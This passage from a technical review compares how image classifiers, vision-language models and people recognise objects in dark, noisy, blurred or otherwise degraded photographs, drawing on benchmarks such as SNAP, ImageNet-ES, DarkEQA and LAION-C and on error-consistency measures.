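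On clean photographs of dog breeds, a probe on the encoder of LLaVA-NEXT, a 2024 model, was right 90.4% of the time, and a probe after the connecting layer was right 87.2% of the time. The model's written answers were right only 31.0% of the time, so the language stage often failed to use breed information that the encoder had captured. A bigger language model helped, but even one with 34 billion parameters reached only 49.4%. The gap was small on easier tasks, such as telling a dog from a car. One likely reason for the large gap on breeds is that only 0.17% of the examples in the last stage of training concerned them.

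The models that Chandhok and colleagues examined date from 2021 to 2024, and newer ones may use more of the encoder's output, but the method matters more here than the exact figures. When a model gives more wrong answers about noisy pictures, the noise may have ruined the encoder's output or changed it just enough to confuse the language stage. VLM-RobustBench can't distinguish between these because it scores only the final answers. Probes on each stage, run on the same pictures with noise, blur and darkening, could show which occurred.

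## Tests with real and simulated low light

A classifier's tolerance of digital darkening only partly carries over to photographs taken in real low light. Classifiers often lose a lot of accuracy on dark photographs, partly because of noise and partly because very dark pictures are unlike most of the photographs in training collections. Brightening the pictures can restore much of the accuracy.

### Real objects in a blacked-out room

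Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) ran the most thorough test with real objects, reported in *SNAP*. They put a camera on a tripod in a blacked-out room, facing a table between two LED panels. The panels gave either 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day, or 10 lux, roughly twilight. At each light level, a laptop stepped the camera through combinations of 18 shutter speeds (from 1/4000 of a second to 30 seconds), seven ISO settings (the gain on the sensor's signal) and five apertures (the width of the lens opening). After discarding photographs in which more than 95% of the pixels were pure black or pure white, they had 37,558 photographs of 100 scenes. Each scene had two to five objects of one kind, such as cups, ties or laptops, on a plain grey cloth.

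Many combinations of settings produce equally bright pictures, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped the photographs by exposure value:

EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

Here N is the aperture number and t is the exposure time in seconds. An aperture of f/8, 1/30 of a second and ISO 100 give an EV of 10.9, close to the value of 11 that suits 1,000 lux. Raising the ISO to 6400 lowers the EV to 4.9, close to the value of 5 that suits 10 lux. Photographs taken with these settings at these light levels both get an "EV offset" of 0, meaning correct exposure. An offset of −1 means one stop too dark, and +1 means one stop too bright.

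The offset therefore describes how bright the picture is, not how much light the sensor collected. The two photographs in the example look about equally bright, but the second was taken with a hundredth of the light, so its signal-to-noise ratio is at best a tenth as high. A photograph that is four stops too dark at ISO 100 has collected about four times as much light as a correctly exposed one at ISO 6400. SNAP tests real under-exposure, including any noise that came with it, but its exposure curves don't separate the effects of darkness and noise.

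Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested 52 models: 23 image classifiers, 16 object detectors (which also mark where each object is) and 13 vision-language models. The classifiers were most accurate at exposure offsets between −2 and +2, and eight of the ten best classifiers matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy in that range. Averaged over all exposures, only two of the 23 came close to their ImageNet accuracy, and the others fell short by 10 to 50%. Exposure accounts for only part of that shortfall. Most of the classifiers also did badly at identifying modern phones, because most ImageNet photographs date from before 2009.

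Under-exposure hurt the classifiers more than over-exposure. Paul and colleagues found the opposite when they changed brightness by computer, with accuracy dropping steeply as images were brightened. A plausible reason is that an over-exposed photograph captures more light, so it has a better signal-to-noise ratio until its pixels reach the maximum, while an under-exposed one has a worse ratio throughout. But the object detectors did worse on over-exposed photographs, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

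Larger models with more training data held up best. ConvNeXt-XXL, a convolutional network trained on about two billion examples to match images to captions, was more than 70% accurate even on photographs that look almost entirely black (offset −5) or almost entirely white (offset +8). Those photographs must still have contained enough information to identify most of the objects, so weaker classifiers' failures on them were often not due to missing information.

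Kotseruba and Tsotsos also compared photographs of the same scene taken with the same offset but different settings, which look nearly identical to a person. Even the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of these groups, and some classifiers were inconsistent on more than 20%. The measure is lenient because it counts a group as inconsistent only if the standard deviation of the scores exceeds their mean. For right-or-wrong answers, this happens only when the classifier is right at least once but less than about half the time, so a classifier that misreads a third of the photographs in a group would count as consistent. Noise varies within these groups because ISO does, but depth of field and the colour of the light vary too.

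### Camera settings in training photographs

Classifiers may fail in the dark partly because they rarely train on dark photographs. Kotseruba and Tsotsos checked this for 13 collections used to train vision models, including ImageNet and LAION-400M, a large set of captioned pictures from the web. The collections list about 1.3 billion images, of which Kotseruba and Tsotsos could download 980 million. Only 44.7 million, or 3.3% of those listed, still had a record of shutter speed, aperture and ISO.

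Cameras set the exposure fully or partly automatically for 72% of the photographs with such records, and photographers set it by hand for 26%. The settings cluster around a few values, such as ISO 100, 200 and 400 and shutter speeds of 1/125, 1/60 and 1/30 of a second. Kotseruba and Tsotsos infer that most of the pictures are well exposed and show well-lit places.

The inference is reasonable but indirect. Camera settings alone don't determine whether a picture is dark, since that also depends on the scene, and the 3.3% of pictures with records (3.8% for ImageNet) may not be typical. But automatic exposure is designed to prevent very dark pictures, and people tend not to post ones that come out badly. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also found more manual settings and a wider range of exposures in LAION, which fits ConvNeXt-XXL's results. The network's size could also explain those results, since it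 was one of the largest they tested.

### People looking at the same photographs

Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested 43 people on 8,600 of the photographs, spread evenly over object types and camera settings. Each person sat in a dark room in front of a calibrated monitor. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern for another 200. The short viewing time and the mask were meant to limit how much the brain could re-examine the image, making for a fairer comparison with networks that process a picture in a single pass. Participants then named the kind of object or counted the objects, by typing an answer or choosing from a list. The vision-language models answered the same questions.

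| | Average over all exposures (%) | Well-exposed photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 89 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 74 | 78 |
| VILA1.5-7B | 68 | 77 |

People did best at an offset of +1, where they got 89% right. Their best score on the easiest task, choosing the object's name from a list, was 98.3%, and four of the models did better. Below an offset of −3, people did no better than chance, which is 25% for questions with four possible counts and about 9% for those with eleven categories. People stayed accurate on over-exposed photographs, where they beat nearly all the models, so their low overall average is mostly due to the dark photographs.

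The models' advantage in the dark is partly an advantage of input. A model receives the stored numbers, and a value of 3 is as easy to read as a value of 203. A person has to tell the two darkest shades of a monitor apart in a fifth of a second, with no time for the eyes to adjust. The result doesn't mean that people are worse than these models at recognising a cup in a room at twilight. It does mean that a picture too dark for a person to make out on a screen can still be usable by a machine. (All the models in the table date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.)

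### Photographing screens and prints

Arranging real objects limits how many categories a test can include, and SNAP has only ten. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, avoided this by photographing existing pictures. They displayed 2,000 images from 200 ImageNet categories on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one using many camera settings, with the ceiling lamps on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES (short for "environment and sensor"), contains 202,000 photographs. The test portion includes shots of each image with 27 manual combinations of settings per light condition, plus five shots with automatic exposure.

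The table gives the accuracy of five classifiers. "Best setting" is the manual setting that gave the highest accuracy.

| Classifier | Original images (%) | Automatic exposure (%) | All manual settings (%) | Best setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
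| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 lost 54 points and DINOv2-g, a vision transformer with 1.1 billion parameters, lost 10. Camera settings mattered at least as much as the choice of network. EfficientNet-B0, which has about 5 million parameters, did better at its best setting than OpenCLIP-h, which has over 100 times as many, did with automatic exposure. The best settings for a network didn't always produce the best-looking photographs, and some of the photographs that suited ResNet-50 were so pale that people would struggle to make out the subject.

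Turning off the lamps in ImageNet-ES made little difference to accuracy. With automatic exposure, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 34.4% to 30.0%, and the three other networks in this comparison changed by between 2.4 and 4.3 points. The effect was probably small because the pictures were shown on a screen, which produces its own light and stays bright in a dark room. "Lights off" therefore shouldn't count as a low-light test. The dark photographs in the set come from fast shutters and narrow apertures, and Baek and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for them.

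Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, dealt with this problem by photographing prints, which only reflect light. They put 1,000 printed images in a small dark enclosure with two adjustable lamps and photographed them under six lighting arrangements, using the same camera settings as the earlier test set. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, contains 192,000 photographs.

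The prints were much harder to classify. In *ImageNet-sES* (2026), Kim, Baek and Kim fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and tested it on both sets. It correctly classified 49.6% of the photographs of screens but only 12.3% of the photographs of prints, compared with about 86% of the originals. The gap suggests that photographs of a screen may be a poor stand-in for photographs of ordinary objects. But it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of dim light, because the average for prints includes settings that would leave a picture almost black or almost white.

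Tolerance of digital damage did not carry over to these photographs. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on pictures with two kinds of heavy digital alteration, AugMix and DeepAugment. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 51.0% to 57.4%, but accuracy on ImageNet-ES slipped from 49.6% to 49.1%. Kim and colleagues later found the same pattern. (Another version of ResNet-50 trained with these alterations did do better on ImageNet-ES, with 61.4% against 50.2% for the plain version, but it had also trained on a much larger collection.)

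Kim and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-ES to 55.5% by replacing half of the fine-tuning images with real recaptured photographs. Because such photographs are slow to collect, they also trained neural networks to simulate them. Each of 128 combinations of lighting and camera settings had its own network, trained on 200 images to make an ordinary picture look as though the camera had taken it under those conditions. Fine-tuning with the simulated photographs gave 54.7%. On the prints, accuracy rose from 12.3% to 16.0% with simulated photographs and to 17.6% with real ones. Classifiers can therefore learn to handle some of these conditions, but on the prints at least, most of the loss remained.

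### The same view with and without noise

A camera can't photograph a dark room without noise, so separating the effects of noise and darkness requires simulation. DarkEQA, the first version of the DarkQA benchmark by Park and colleagues, has about 9,400 multiple-choice questions on 3,911 computer-rendered views of homes. The questions cover the type of room, what it is suitable for, whether an object is present, an object's colour, and which object is closest. Park and colleagues darkened every view by 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops, and made each dark picture with and without noise.

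In the noise-free version, a cut of four stops leaves 1/16 of the light, but because of the encoding curve the stored value falls only to 2^(−4/2.2), or about 0.28, of its original value. A pixel of 200 becomes 57, and the example row of six pixels (50, 54, 200, 58, 120, 124) becomes 14, 15, 57, 16, 34, 35. The six values are still distinct and in the same order. At nine stops the factor is about 0.06 and the row becomes 3, 3, 12, 3, 7, 7. The bright line is still there, but the small differences between neighbouring pixels are gone, and an 8-bit picture has at most 16 of its 256 levels left.

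The noisy version takes more steps. A program first reverses the camera's processing to estimate the raw sensor signal, in which each position records only red, green or blue. It then adds four kinds of noise:

- For shot noise, the program divides the signal by a number between 100 and 300, draws a random photon count for each position, and multiplies the result back up.
- Read noise includes occasional large errors and a slight colour cast.
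- Row noise shifts all the values in a row by the same random amount, which shows up as faint horizontal bands.
- Quantisation noise is the rounding error that arises when the sensor's signal becomes whole numbers.

Finally, the program rebuilds a colour picture, reduces the light by the chosen number of stops and saves the result with 256 levels per colour.

The table gives percentage accuracy for darkening alone before the slash and for darkening with noise after it. Park and colleagues tested GPT-4o only with noise.

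| Model | No cut | 2 stops | 4 stops | 6 stops | 7.5 stops | 9 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.6 | 65.2 / 57.4 | 63.3 / 56.9 | 59.5 / 52.6 | 55.2 / 46.9 | 47.1 / 39.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 75.7 | 75.9 / 70.3 | 75.3 / 69.0 | 73.1 / 65.0 | 67.7 / 56.6 | 52.2 / 41.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.1 | 73.9 / 68.5 | 74.0 / 67.1 | 71.8 / 61.7 | 66.8 / 55.3 | 55.6 / 42.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.9 | 74.0 / 68.5 | 73.1 / 66.4 | 69.3 / 59.5 | 62.9 / 50.5 | 45.9 / 31.5 |
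| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.8 | 72.3 / 66.4 | 71.9 / 65.3 | 68.5 / 57.4 | 58.3 / 46.1 | 36.8 / 31.8 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 74.8 | 75.0 / 69.0 | 74.3 / 68.0 | 72.0 / 63.3 | 65.5 / 55.4 | 49.2 / 37.7 |
| Average of the six | 73.0 | 72.7 / 66.7 | 72.0 / 65.4 | 69.0 / 59.9 | 62.7 / 51.8 | 47.8 / 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | – / 70.8 | – / 70.5 | – / 66.9 | – / 64.4 | – / 59.3 |

Without noise, removing 15/16 of the light (four stops) lowered the six open models' scores by an average of 1 point. Adding noise lowered them by another 6.6. At 7.5 stops, darkness lowered scores by 10.2 points and noise by another 10.9. At nine stops, the drops were 25.2 points from darkness and 10.4 from noise. The models therefore tolerate darkening, but only up to a point somewhere beyond six stops.

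The effect of darkening also depends on the task. Saxena and colleagues' darkening to a tenth, which is about 7.3 stops, lowered the average score in their benchmark by 1.6 points. DarkEQA's similar cut of 7.5 stops lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 7.3 points and the 32-billion-parameter version's by 11. Colour may be part of the reason, because a picture with 25 levels per colour still shows shapes well but makes hues hard to tell apart. At 7.5 and 9 stops with noise, the models did worse on colour questions than GPT-4 did by guessing from the wording without seeing the picture. At 9 stops, the same was true for questions about the type of room.

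The comparison between the two versions has a flaw that affects the smaller cuts in light most. Park and colleagues describe the noise as depending on the level of darkness, but their procedure takes the noise settings from the same ranges at every level and adds the noise before cutting the light. Dividing the signal by 100 to 300 corresponds to losing 6.6 to 8.2 stops, so the picture with a two-stop cut has the grain of a much darker scene. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons in good light, a real four-stop loss leaves 625, with a random variation of 4%, while the simulated shot noise would be 10 to 17%. The 6-point losses at two and four stops are therefore probably too large for ordinary dim rooms. At nine stops, the simulation adds somewhat too little shot noise.

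The noisy pictures also go through an extra conversion to raw data and back, which can soften fine detail. Park and colleagues did not test that conversion without noise, so the conversion may cause some of the loss that seems to come from noise.

### Brightening the picture again

An obvious remedy is to brighten the picture before giving it to the model. Park and colleagues tried this with DarkIR, a neural network that brightens and cleans up dark photographs. On average across the six open models, it worked far better on pictures without noise.

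| Cut in light | Darkening alone (%) | Darkening, then DarkIR (%) | Darkening and noise (%) | Darkening and noise, then DarkIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stops | 72.7 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 62.0 |
| 4 stops | 72.0 | 71.7 | 65.4 | 57.4 |
| 6 stops | 69.0 | 70.9 | 59.9 | 53.9 |
| 7.5 stops | 62.7 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 58.7 |
| 9 stops | 47.8 | 68.9 | 37.4 | 61.5 |

On pictures darkened by nine stops without noise, DarkIR raised accuracy from 47.8% to 68.9%, 4 points below the score on the original pictures. The darkened files still held most of the information the models needed, in pixel values between 0 and 15, but the models did not use it until DarkIR had spread those values out.

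With noise, DarkIR lowered accuracy at two, four and six stops and raised it substantially at 7.5 and nine. Accuracy after enhancement was even higher at nine stops than at six. Park and colleagues suspect that enhancement networks suit particular levels of darkness. Rounding may also contribute, since a picture with only 16 levels can't record faint grain. Whatever the cause, a robot that always ran DarkIR would recognize objects less accurately in moderately dim rooms. Park and colleagues also point out that an enhanced picture can look fine to people and still be hard for a model to classify.

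An alternative is to change the camera settings, which can reduce the noise itself. In 2025, Baek and colleagues built and tested Lens, a system that takes several photographs of a scene with different settings and keeps the one with the highest top score from the classifier. It needs no retraining and improved accuracy by up to 47.6%. However, a long exposure helps only if nothing moves, so it works better for stationary objects than for pedestrians.

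### A person in a field at midnight

Security cameras have to spot people at night, often from far away. For *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 3D software to render a desert, an open field and a wharf, in daylight or at midnight. Each scene contains one person 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from a simulated security camera. The researchers asked 17 vision-language models whether a person was visible, and also tested YOLO11x, a conventional object detector.

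In some night images, the person is too dark or too distant for a human to see, and the correct answer is "no". Human annotators judged whether the person was visible in 2,000 night images, and a program trained on their judgements labelled the rest.

| Model | Day, accuracy (%) | Midnight, accuracy (%) | Night vision, accuracy (%) | Midnight, macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 78.0 | 54.7 | 56.9 | 49.0 |
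| GPT-4o mini | 89.5 | 64.3 | 76.4 | 58.1 |
| Molmo-7B | 92.0 | 65.3 | 78.7 | 58.8 |
| InternVL3-1B | 98.3 | 75.0 | 84.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 99.5 | 78.8 | 83.9 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100.0 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 52.4 |

All of these models were 14 to 27 points less accurate at midnight. Accuracy overstates how well some of them performed, because every scene contains a person and a model that always answered "yes" would be right nearly every time in daylight. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging separate scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so a model that never answers "no" stays below 50%. Gemma 3 4B has the highest accuracy at midnight but a macro-F1 of 52.4%, so it probably answered "yes" to almost everything. No model averaged a macro-F1 above 71% at midnight.

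The night-vision column shows accuracy on the same midnight scenes after a program brightened them, removed noise and increased local contrast, as many security cameras do. Accuracy rose for 17 of the 18 models and fell only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The correct answers to some questions may also have changed, because a person who is invisible in the original can become visible after processing.

Rendering gives exact control over distance and light, but Yee and colleagues do not mention simulating sensor noise. The midnight scenes are therefore closer to DarkEQA's noise-free pictures than to real night photographs, and a real camera would probably give worse results.

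### Noise, lost grey levels and unfamiliar exposure

A model could fail on dark photographs because noise covers the content, because too few grey levels remain, or because its training included few images that dark. DarkEQA allows a rough estimate of each effect. At nine stops of darkening with noise, the six open models lost an average of 35.6 points. Brightening the noise-free pictures recovered 21.1 points, a reasonable estimate of the loss from unfamiliar exposure. The 4.1 points not recovered are an estimate of the loss from missing grey levels. Noise accounts for the other 10.4 points, or 7.4 if the noisy and noise-free pictures are compared after brightening.

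These estimates are rough because DarkIR introduces errors of its own. It lowered accuracy by nearly 2 points on noise-free pictures with a two-stop cut. It has also learned what photographs usually look like and may fill in detail that the dark picture had lost, which would make the loss of grey levels look smaller than it is. But neither effect seems large enough to change the order at nine stops, with unfamiliar exposure first, noise second and lost grey levels third.

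At four stops, the causes rank differently. Darkening alone lowered the score by 1 point, so unfamiliar exposure and lost grey levels together can't have much effect, and noise caused nearly all of the loss. The effect of noise in a real room at that light level is less certain, because DarkEQA adds too much noise to its brighter pictures.

No test has yet separated the effect of noise from that of brightness in real photographs, but SNAP's photographs could be used for one. Each file records the ISO setting, shutter speed and aperture, and many scenes appear in photographs that are equally bright but were taken with very different amounts of light. Sorting the photographs by ISO within each exposure level would show how much accuracy falls when noise rises and brightness stays the same.

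## Comparisons with human observers

Noise, blur and darkening have no common scale of severity, but human accuracy can provide one. If people recognise 75% of objects at a certain noise level and 75% at a certain contrast level, the two settings are equally hard for people, and comparing a network's accuracy at the two settings shows which is harder for the network. People also misidentify objects when pictures are grainy or blurry enough, so a drop in a network's accuracy is surprising only if people's accuracy drops less.

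In the first careful comparisons, in 2017 and 2018, people handled noise and blur far better than networks did. The best models have since matched or surpassed people on most corruptions, but they still tend to fail on different images from the ones people get wrong.

### How to test people and networks on equal terms

ImageNet's categories are finer than the ones people normally use. It has over a hundred for dog breeds alone, and most people who see a German shepherd would just say "dog". Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues therefore chose 16 everyday categories for *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018): five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). To get a network's answer, they added up its softmax outputs within each category and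 took the largest total. Suppose a network gives 0.30 to "tabby cat", 0.20 to "German shepherd" and 0.15 to "collie". Its top ImageNet category is a cat, but its answer among the 16 is "dog", by 0.35 to 0.30. With 16 categories, random guessing is right 6.25% of the time.

People can also take a longer look. To keep human viewing closer to a network's single pass, Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and then a mask for another 200, timing that Kotseruba and Tsotsos later adopted. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

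The 2018 study covers 12 ways of changing a picture and 82,880 human answers. Only a handful of people took part in each experiment, but each answered more than a thousand times. This design is common in perception research, where a few precise measurements made in a dark room with a calibrated screen are often more useful than many imprecise ones.

The test conditions didn't favour people. They saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, which is less than anyone gets in ordinary life, and the networks had already trained on the clean versions of the test photographs, which came from ImageNet. The networks were more accurate than people on undamaged colour photographs. People who saw a cat clicked on "cat" 77.5% of the time and on "dog" 11.7% of the time, while VGG-16 classified 96.8% of the cats correctly.

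### Noise, blur and low contrast in 2017 and 2018

The cat figures come from a smaller, earlier study with the same procedure, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), which also gives exact accuracies for noise. The researchers first turned the pictures grey and cut their contrast to 30%, so that the noise would seldom push a pixel past black or white. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the researchers then added uniform noise, a random number for each pixel between −w and w, with every number in that range equally likely. Because of the first step, the pictures in the "no noise" column below were already somewhat degraded.

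| Observer | No noise (%) | Noise, w = 0.1 (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5 | 75.1 | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 | 50.7 |

The noise lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points and the networks' by about nine times as much. It was uniform noise with w = 0.1, which has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3, or 0.058. Since the picture had only 30% of its contrast left, that is equivalent to about 0.19 on a full-contrast photograph, near the middle of the ImageNet-C range of 0.08 to 0.38.

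Geirhos and colleagues also looked for the noise levels at which people and networks did about equally well, to within 5 points.

| Observer | w for about 46% accuracy | w for about 17% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | 0.06 | 0.10 |

People tolerated three to six times as much noise as the networks. This ratio is a better summary than the gap in accuracy, which depends on the noise level and disappears once both perform at chance.

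At a noise level of w = 0.35, each network gave most pictures the same label, while people still spread their answers across the 16 categories. AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures, GoogLeNet answered "bottle" for 86%, and VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152, a newer and deeper network, also answered "bottle" almost every time under strong noise. It answered "dog" or "bird" when they scrambled the positions of the light and dark ripples that make up a picture.

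One measure of this collapse is the entropy of the answers, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers that go to each category. It is 4 bits if all 16 categories are chosen equally often and 0 if a single category gets every answer. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet it was close to 0 at w = 0.6. The categories the networks chose most often didn't match the training frequencies and changed from one corruption to another, so the networks don't seem to have been falling back on whatever was most common in training, as a sensible observer might when unable to make anything out.

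Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ResNet-50's accuracy collapsed only because always taking its highest-scoring answer hid correct answers ranked lower. They drew its answers at random in proportion to its outputs, after flattening the outputs until its answers were as varied as people's. At w = 0.1 its accuracy was below 10%, compared with 75% for people, so the collapse was not just a side effect of picking the highest score. The networks' outputs were also an unreliable sign of errors. As the noise grew, the networks at first became less certain, as they should, but at some of the stronger levels they became more certain again.

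Geirhos and colleagues blurred images using Gaussian kernels with a σ of up to 40 pixels, and people again clearly outperformed the networks. At low contrast, however, people beat the three networks in the 2018 study by only a small margin, and one network in the 2017 study matched them. At full contrast, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored between 91% and 94%. At 1% contrast, people, GoogLeNet and AlexNet performed at chance, but VGG-16 still classified 17.5% of the images correctly, even though they contained at most four grey levels.

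Part of the human lead on low-contrast pictures came from the file format. The researchers had first saved the pictures as JPEGs, which discard faint detail, and a low-contrast picture consists entirely of faint detail. When they switched to a lossless format, average accuracy over all contrast levels rose by 8.8 points for VGG-16, 3.3 for GoogLeNet and 2.7 for people. The file format made almost no difference to the noise results.

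These old networks therefore show a pattern similar to the one in the tests without people. Noise and blur hurt the networks much more than they hurt people, but shrinking all differences between pixels by the same factor hurts both to a similar degree.

### Fine-tuned networks and a shorter look

People have seen many blurry and grainy pictures, but these networks had trained almost entirely on high-quality ones. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, considered this an unfair advantage for people, so they trained the networks on some blurry and grainy pictures too. They also limited the viewing time to 100 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement, so that people had to rely on a first overall impression.

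Dodge and Karam deliberately gave eight people an easy task, sorting photographs into eight categories such as butterfly, elephant and llama. The participants scored 99.3% on clean photographs. Dodge and Karam then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 200 levels (a σ of 0.78) or Gaussian blur with a σ of up to 10 pixels. They adapted VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 to the eight categories with 200 photographs, once using only clean copies and once with half of the copies distorted at random strengths.

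People were far more accurate than the networks trained only on clean photographs. When the images were heavily degraded, those networks again tended to assign every image to the same class. The networks trained on degraded photographs came close to human accuracy at most levels of degradation but were less accurate than people at the highest levels. Of these networks, ResNet-50 was the most accurate on noise, and VGG-16 came closest to human accuracy on blur.

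The scoring probably exaggerated the human lead at medium strengths. To save time, Dodge and Karam started with the most damaged version of each picture, moved to a milder one after a wrong answer, and counted a right answer as right for all milder versions too. A person who can't see anything and guesses afresh each time gets 12.5% right on the first try, but has credit for 1 − (7/8)⁴, or 41%, after four. A network that always answers "llama" is right only on the llamas, so it stays at 12.5% however many tries it gets. The scoring can't explain the human lead at the highest strength, where everyone had only one try and people still beat even the networks trained on damaged pictures.

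Another weakness is that a plain cross, rather than a mask, followed each picture. People's brains could keep processing the picture after it disappeared, so showing it for only 100 milliseconds may have limited them less than one might expect.

With much more training, networks could outperform people. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on one type of corruption. The networks outperformed people on that type but often failed on others.

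### How models caught up

By 2021 some models could match people without such special training. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, with 85,120 human answers. Most of the sets came from the 2018 study, but this time several people saw the same pictures, so their mistakes can be compared one by one.

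The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise and low contrast. People were still more accurate on the other five, of which blur was the only classic corruption. The remaining four were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

The amount of training data made the biggest difference. The networks of 2017 and 2018 had trained on roughly a million photographs. On average over the 17 sets, a vision transformer trained on 14 million beat people, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million, beat them by a large margin. Convolutional networks of familiar design, including a ResNet-50, also improved greatly when trained on 940 million pictures, so the design of the old networks was not the main obstacle.

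But very large collections from the web contain noisy and blurry pictures, so these models may simply have been trained on such damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M for pictures with corruptions like those in ImageNet-C and found them easily. They then invented six kinds of damage that are unlikely to appear in pictures online, each at five strengths, and tested 58 vision models on them, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers. Each person saw two kinds of damage, so about six people judged each kind.

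The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score among the models the researchers list results for, and it doesn't always come from the same model.

| Damage | Average person | Best person | Best model | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles replaced by other pictures (mosaic) | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Picture redrawn in vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
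| Shifted strips and colours (glitch) | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Overlaid stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 7.0 |

The best model beat the best person on four of the six kinds of image damage, tied on the glitch and lost on the mosaic. This comparison favors the models because it picks the best performer separately for each kind of damage, and there were far more models than people to pick from. But EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, beat the average person on all six. ResNet-50, which represents older models here, did far worse than people on every kind. People had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, so a lack of viewing time can't explain why the stronger models beat them.

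The luminance checkerboard is the most relevant of the six. A program divides the picture into a 14 × 14 grid and alternately lightens and darkens the cells, by 50 levels at the mildest setting and by 150 or more at the harshest. The best model got 98.6% right and the best person 63.4%. One of the other transformers scored 57% at the harshest setting, and 93% after training on pictures with the same damage. Even the harshest setting therefore left enough information to identify most of the objects.

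Some cells get brighter while others get darker, so this is not really a darkening test, and the new edges between cells may bother people most. ResNet-50's 23% also shows that this damage is very different from uniform darkening, which older networks often tolerate well. Still, the strongest models cope with large local changes in brightness much better than people do, at least on a screen.

### How to compare mistakes

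Two observers can have the same accuracy but fail on entirely different pictures. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency to detect this. It applies the statistic Cohen's kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong.

Suppose a person and a network classify the same 100 pictures, and the person gets 80 right and the network 70. If their successes were independent, both would be right on about 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the pictures and both wrong on about 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. They would therefore agree (both right or both wrong) on about 62% of the pictures by chance.

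Now suppose that both are actually right on 62 pictures and both wrong on 12, which makes 74% agreement. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.32

A κ of 0 means that the person and the network agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. A second network with the same accuracy, 70 pictures right, has a κ of 0 because it shares only 56 successes and 6 failures with the person.

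Although κ corrects for chance, it still depends partly on accuracy. If one observer gets 80 of 100 pictures right and another gets 70, they can agree on at most 90 (both right on 70 and both wrong on 20), so κ can't exceed 0.74. The limit is much lower when one observer is far less accurate than the other. If people get 45% of noisy pictures right and a network answers "bottle" every time, which is right for one picture in 16, κ can be at most 0.15. A value near zero then mostly means that the network has failed, and we can learn little from it about how the network processes images.

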